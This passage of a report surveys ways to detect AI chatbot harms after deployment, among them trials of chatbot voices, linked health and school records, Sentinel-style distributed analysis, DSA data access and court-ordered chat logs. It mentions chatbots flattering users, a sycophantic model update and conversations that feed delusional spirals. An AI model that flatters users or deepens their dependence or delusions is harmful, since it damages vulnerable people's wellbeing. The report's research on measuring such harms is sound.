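People who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but the differences were about a tenth of a point or less on four- or five-point scales. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

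The text version also gave the most supportive replies, with about 47% of its messages showing empathy, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. A provider that graded only the replies would probably have ranked text first, although text users did slightly worse on the questionnaires. Usage monitoring can't detect this kind of mismatch because the provider doesn't know how lonely its users are.

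In that comparison, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot, but the voices affected this time. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes some of that harm from the result.

The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk, so this finding doesn't come from random assignment. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the trial. Because there was no group without a chatbot, the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

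Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and nobody averaged half an hour. The people in the donated chats had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages within months. A trial of light use can't reveal much about such heavy users, and it would be unethical to expose participants to weeks of flattery to see whether they become deluded.

Researchers could instead ask existing heavy users to join a trial in which a random half stop using the model for a month. The most attached users would be the most likely to refuse, but researchers would still learn more about the effects of heavy use from a trial of the others.

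### Cohorts linked to other records

Four weeks is also too short to detect the loss of a skill or a friendship. In a linked cohort, researchers record people's AI use and match it with information that hospitals, schools or tax offices already keep. This lets them follow people for years, even those who delete the app and stop answering questionnaires.

The Chinese study that found lower exam marks among students who used AI is close to this design, because the researchers matched the students' own start dates with marks the schools already had.

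Health records have so far provided less evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large number of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These cases may never have reached an AI provider or a newspaper. The true number could be much higher, because a psychiatrist has to think to ask about chatbots and then write down the answer. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many of the other patients used chatbots.

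A linked cohort is the most promising way to find late harms that leave a record, such as a hospital admission or a failed exam. It would miss a friendship that slowly fades, because that leaves no record. The main difficulty is again confounding.

### Outages, bans and staggered launches

Sometimes access to AI changes for reasons unrelated to the people using it. Suppose a companion app launches in the north of a country in January and in the south a year later. During that year, the number of teenagers who seek help for self-harm changes as follows:

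| | Before, per 100,000 | After, per 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (app available) | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| South (not yet available) | 180 | 195 | +15 |

The rise in the south is an estimate of how much cases would have risen in the north without the app. Subtracting it leaves 15 extra cases per 100,000 teenagers. If a tenth of northern teenagers used the app and it affected nobody else, that is 150 extra cases per 100,000 users. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so a school closure in the north that spring would make the estimate unreliable.

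Comparing how often a common problem occurs with and without an app can reveal extra cases without anyone having to identify which ones the app caused. An example from medicine is the fall in heart attacks in Boston after rofecoxib was withdrawn. For AI, the ALEKS study made a similar comparison using ChatGPT's release, with graph problems as the comparison group.

Outages and short bans are useful only for effects that appear and disappear quickly. If a chatbot is down for six hours, teachers might see fewer finished essays, but students wouldn't regain a lost skill in that time. Many users would also switch to a competitor, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Staggered launches last longer, and a provider could make them far more informative by randomizing the order of the regions.

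### Sentinel

Pharmacovigilance once relied heavily on doctors to report suspected harms from drugs. Active surveillance, in which investigators look for harm in a defined population without waiting for reports, avoids much of the delay that allowed rofecoxib to stay on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began building such a system, called Sentinel, in 2008. By July 2014 its pilot version covered more than 178 million people. *Integrating Real-World Evidence in the Regulatory Decision-Making Process* reports that Sentinel can now analyse information on more than 300 million people.

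No central office holds all these medical records. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* describes a network of 18 health plans and care systems, each of which keeps its own data. An analysis works like this:

1. Each organisation converts its records into the same format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same everywhere.
2. A central team writes one program, for example to count heart attacks among people who started a new drug.
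3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers.
4. The organisations send back only summary results, and the central team combines them.

Suppose three insurers compare a new drug with an older one, with equal numbers of patients on each:

| Insurer | Patients on each drug | Cases, new drug | Cases, older drug | Difference | Typical difference due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
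| A | 20,000 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 50,000 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 11 |
| C | 30,000 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Together | 100,000 | 145 | 100 | 45 | 16 |

No insurer can be confident from its own results that the new drug is worse, because each difference is less than twice what chance typically produces. The combined difference is almost three times what chance typically produces, and no patient's record has left its insurer.

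*Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries* describes an analysis in which 15 organisations ran the same program to study which diabetes drugs pregnant women were taking. Researchers lack this kind of exposure measurement for AI. According to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, people have used Sentinel's format for hundreds of privacy-preserving analyses.

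Sentinel is best suited to detecting harms too rare for one hospital to recognise, though it can also detect an increase in common ones. But it has historically relied on insurance claims, which record only billed care. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes plans to fill some of the gaps with more detailed health records, though these would still miss people who never see a doctor.

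### What an AI version would need

An equivalent system for AI would need records of who used which model, when and how much. It would also need outcomes that different organisations record in the same way, such as diagnosis codes or exam results, and a lawful way to link each person's usage to their outcomes.

Linking people's use to their health records is the hardest part, and it is harder for AI than for medicines. A US health insurer usually has a patient's prescriptions and hospital bills in the same database, so it can run the analysis itself. A chatbot's provider has a person's hours of use, but a hospital has the diagnosis. Running the same analysis program at both would count the users and the patients without showing who was in both groups.

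An independent body could match usage records with hospital records for people who agree to take part. The provider would send only monthly hours of use and model versions, the hospital would send diagnosis codes, and the body would delete the names after matching. Some organisations could skip this step because they already have both usage and outcome data. For example, a school district that gives its pupils a chatbot can have both their usage records and their marks, so a group of districts could copy Sentinel's design almost directly.

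The exposure data would still be incomplete, because people use several chatbots and some run open-weight models at home. Suppose a chatbot causes six extra cases of some harm per 10,000 users. If a third of the people the study counts as non-users actually use an equally harmful rival, the study would find an excess of only four cases per 10,000.

### The proposal for government monitoring

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and connect this kind of information. Companies that host models would report usage by region and sector, and minutes of downtime per month. Application developers would report what people use AI for, such as therapy or screening job applicants. Governments would combine this data with incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

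Such reporting has precedents. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to supply specific data. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few requests and adding more as officials learn which figures are useful.

Regional totals would cost little and reveal almost nothing about individuals. They would provide the exposure data missing from studies of staggered launches, and the downtime figures would do the same for studies of outages. But Stein and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that people can infer causal connections by combining these figures with data on society. A region with more chatbot use and more anxiety may just have more students. Without a sudden change in access or a link between individual records, the totals would mostly produce suggestive correlations.

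They acknowledge other problems. Voluntary reporting would attract some companies more than others, and companies that have to publish how much misuse they find have a reason to find less. When individuals run open-weight models on their own machines, there is no large host to ask for the figures.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes some companies share data. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties under the act. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, reduce them, and pay for an outside audit. These risks include harm to children, public health and elections. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand,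 and the publication that ran it built an AI search tool to help people use them. The companies write the assessments themselves, so a harm they haven't thought of may well be missing.

Article 40 of the DSA is more useful for finding such harms. It gives researchers access to data that is already public, and it lets approved researchers request internal data. The internal data could include the results of randomised trials that a company has already run by giving different users different versions of its product.

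Getting internal data takes a long time. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for most of the large companies is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), regulators assess the applications and act as intermediaries with the companies. Applicants need a research institution, independence from commercial interests, a question about systemic risk and a plan for protecting the data. They must apply separately for each platform.

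Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for data access on 28 October 2025, and the regulator rejected their application almost four months later for failing five of seven criteria (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly about social media. In a talk in September 2026, the researcher Katrin Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

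The campaign group AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI-written search summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the group is already using its access, but this doesn't fit Weller's account, and AlgorithmWatch describes only a request.

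On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the rules.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and a conversation about someone's feelings may involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. Researchers studying delusions or dependence will need that argument to be accepted.

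Companion apps with too few EU users to reach the threshold escape these extra duties altogether.

### Court orders

Courts can obtain data that companies refuse to give researchers. In the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. On 5 January 2026 a second judge upheld the order, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

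The 20 million conversations are a random sample, so they would be very useful for measuring rare harms. If a harm occurred once in 200,000 conversations, the sample would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But the plaintiffs are looking for copied articles, and a protective order limits how they can use the material. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, so it ends five months before the sycophantic update.

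The lawsuits over suicides and delusions could reveal different evidence, such as what OpenAI's classifiers flagged in a particular conversation and who read it. This would help distinguish harms that went undetected from harms that were flagged but neglected. But legal discovery begins only after somebody has noticed a harm, blamed the company and found a lawyer, so it is a poor way to find harms nobody suspects.

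### The cost to privacy

OpenAI objected to the order for 20 million chats in a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, arguing that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were adequate protection.

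Those protections are weaker for chats than for most data. Someone who describes their job, their town and their divorce may be recognisable without a name. Linking chats to medical records would make the data even more dangerous, since a thief, a future government or an insurer might want it. Even if the linked data never leaked, its existence could discourage people from confiding. The woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts might have told nobody if she had expected the conversation to end up in a health database.

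Most of the studies described here, however, don't need the text of conversations. Hours of use, dates and model versions are enough to test whether heavy users fail more exams or go to hospital more often. Researchers who need the text can ask users to donate it, as Moore and colleagues did.

Summary results need protection too. Suppose one query shows that 14 heavy users in a county went to hospital, and a second, which leaves out one village, shows 13. The difference shows that one heavy user from that village went to hospital, and neighbours may be able to guess who. Whoever runs the system therefore has to limit which queries people can combine, as well as withhold very small counts.

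Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if a company really cared about privacy, it wouldn't collect and keep so much data. This is a good argument for deleting conversations sooner, but a weaker one against keeping a short record of hours and model versions.

Consent helps justify a study but makes its results less reliable, because people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform or search engine that identifies systemic risks will probably also have to carry out a formal assessment of the risks to people's data.

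### Whether the results can be trusted in time

Observational studies often mislead, as the arguments over exams and colonoscopies show. Researchers can partly check for this by including an outcome that chatbots could hardly affect, as the Boston study did with appendicitis. If heavy users also have more appendicitis, the groups probably differ in some way that the study hasn't accounted for. A result can pass this check and still be wrong, but failing it is a good reason for doubt.

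Trials avoid this problem, but most are small and short. Linking participants to exam or health records would make it cheap to follow them for years after the trial ends. Researchers could also invite a random group of people to use a chatbot without requiring them to, which is easier on a large scale. But if the invitation raises the share who use it by only 20 percentage points, the measured difference between the invited and uninvited groups is a fifth of the effect of using the chatbot, and the trial needs 25 times as many people to detect it. Only a provider or a government could easily run a trial that large.

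A model may be out of use by the time a long study of it ends, so it is best to study behaviours that later models might share. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 excerpts from the chat transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, has a current model continue each one, and checks for 16 behaviours associated with such spirals. Current models still showed these behaviours, though this doesn't prove that the chatbots would harm anyone. Developers can use this method to test a new model within days for behaviours that took months to identify in older ones.

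The best method to try first depends on why monitoring misses the harm:

| Why monitoring misses the harm | Method most likely to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined it | Donated chats | Can't show how common it is |
| Users don't notice or report it | Repeated surveys that measure well-being | People in crisis may not answer |
| It is rare | One program run on many organisations' health records | Needs data on AI use, and finds only harms that reach a doctor |
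| It adds to a common problem | Staggered launches and other sudden changes in access | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| It appears late | Cohorts linked to school, health or employment records | Users may differ from non-users in other ways |
| It is spread thinly | Very large randomised trials | Usually needs the provider's cooperation |
| The victims are not users | Surveys that include non-users | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
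| The model runs on other people's computers | Surveys, and the records of companies that deploy it | Individuals who misuse it have reason to lie |
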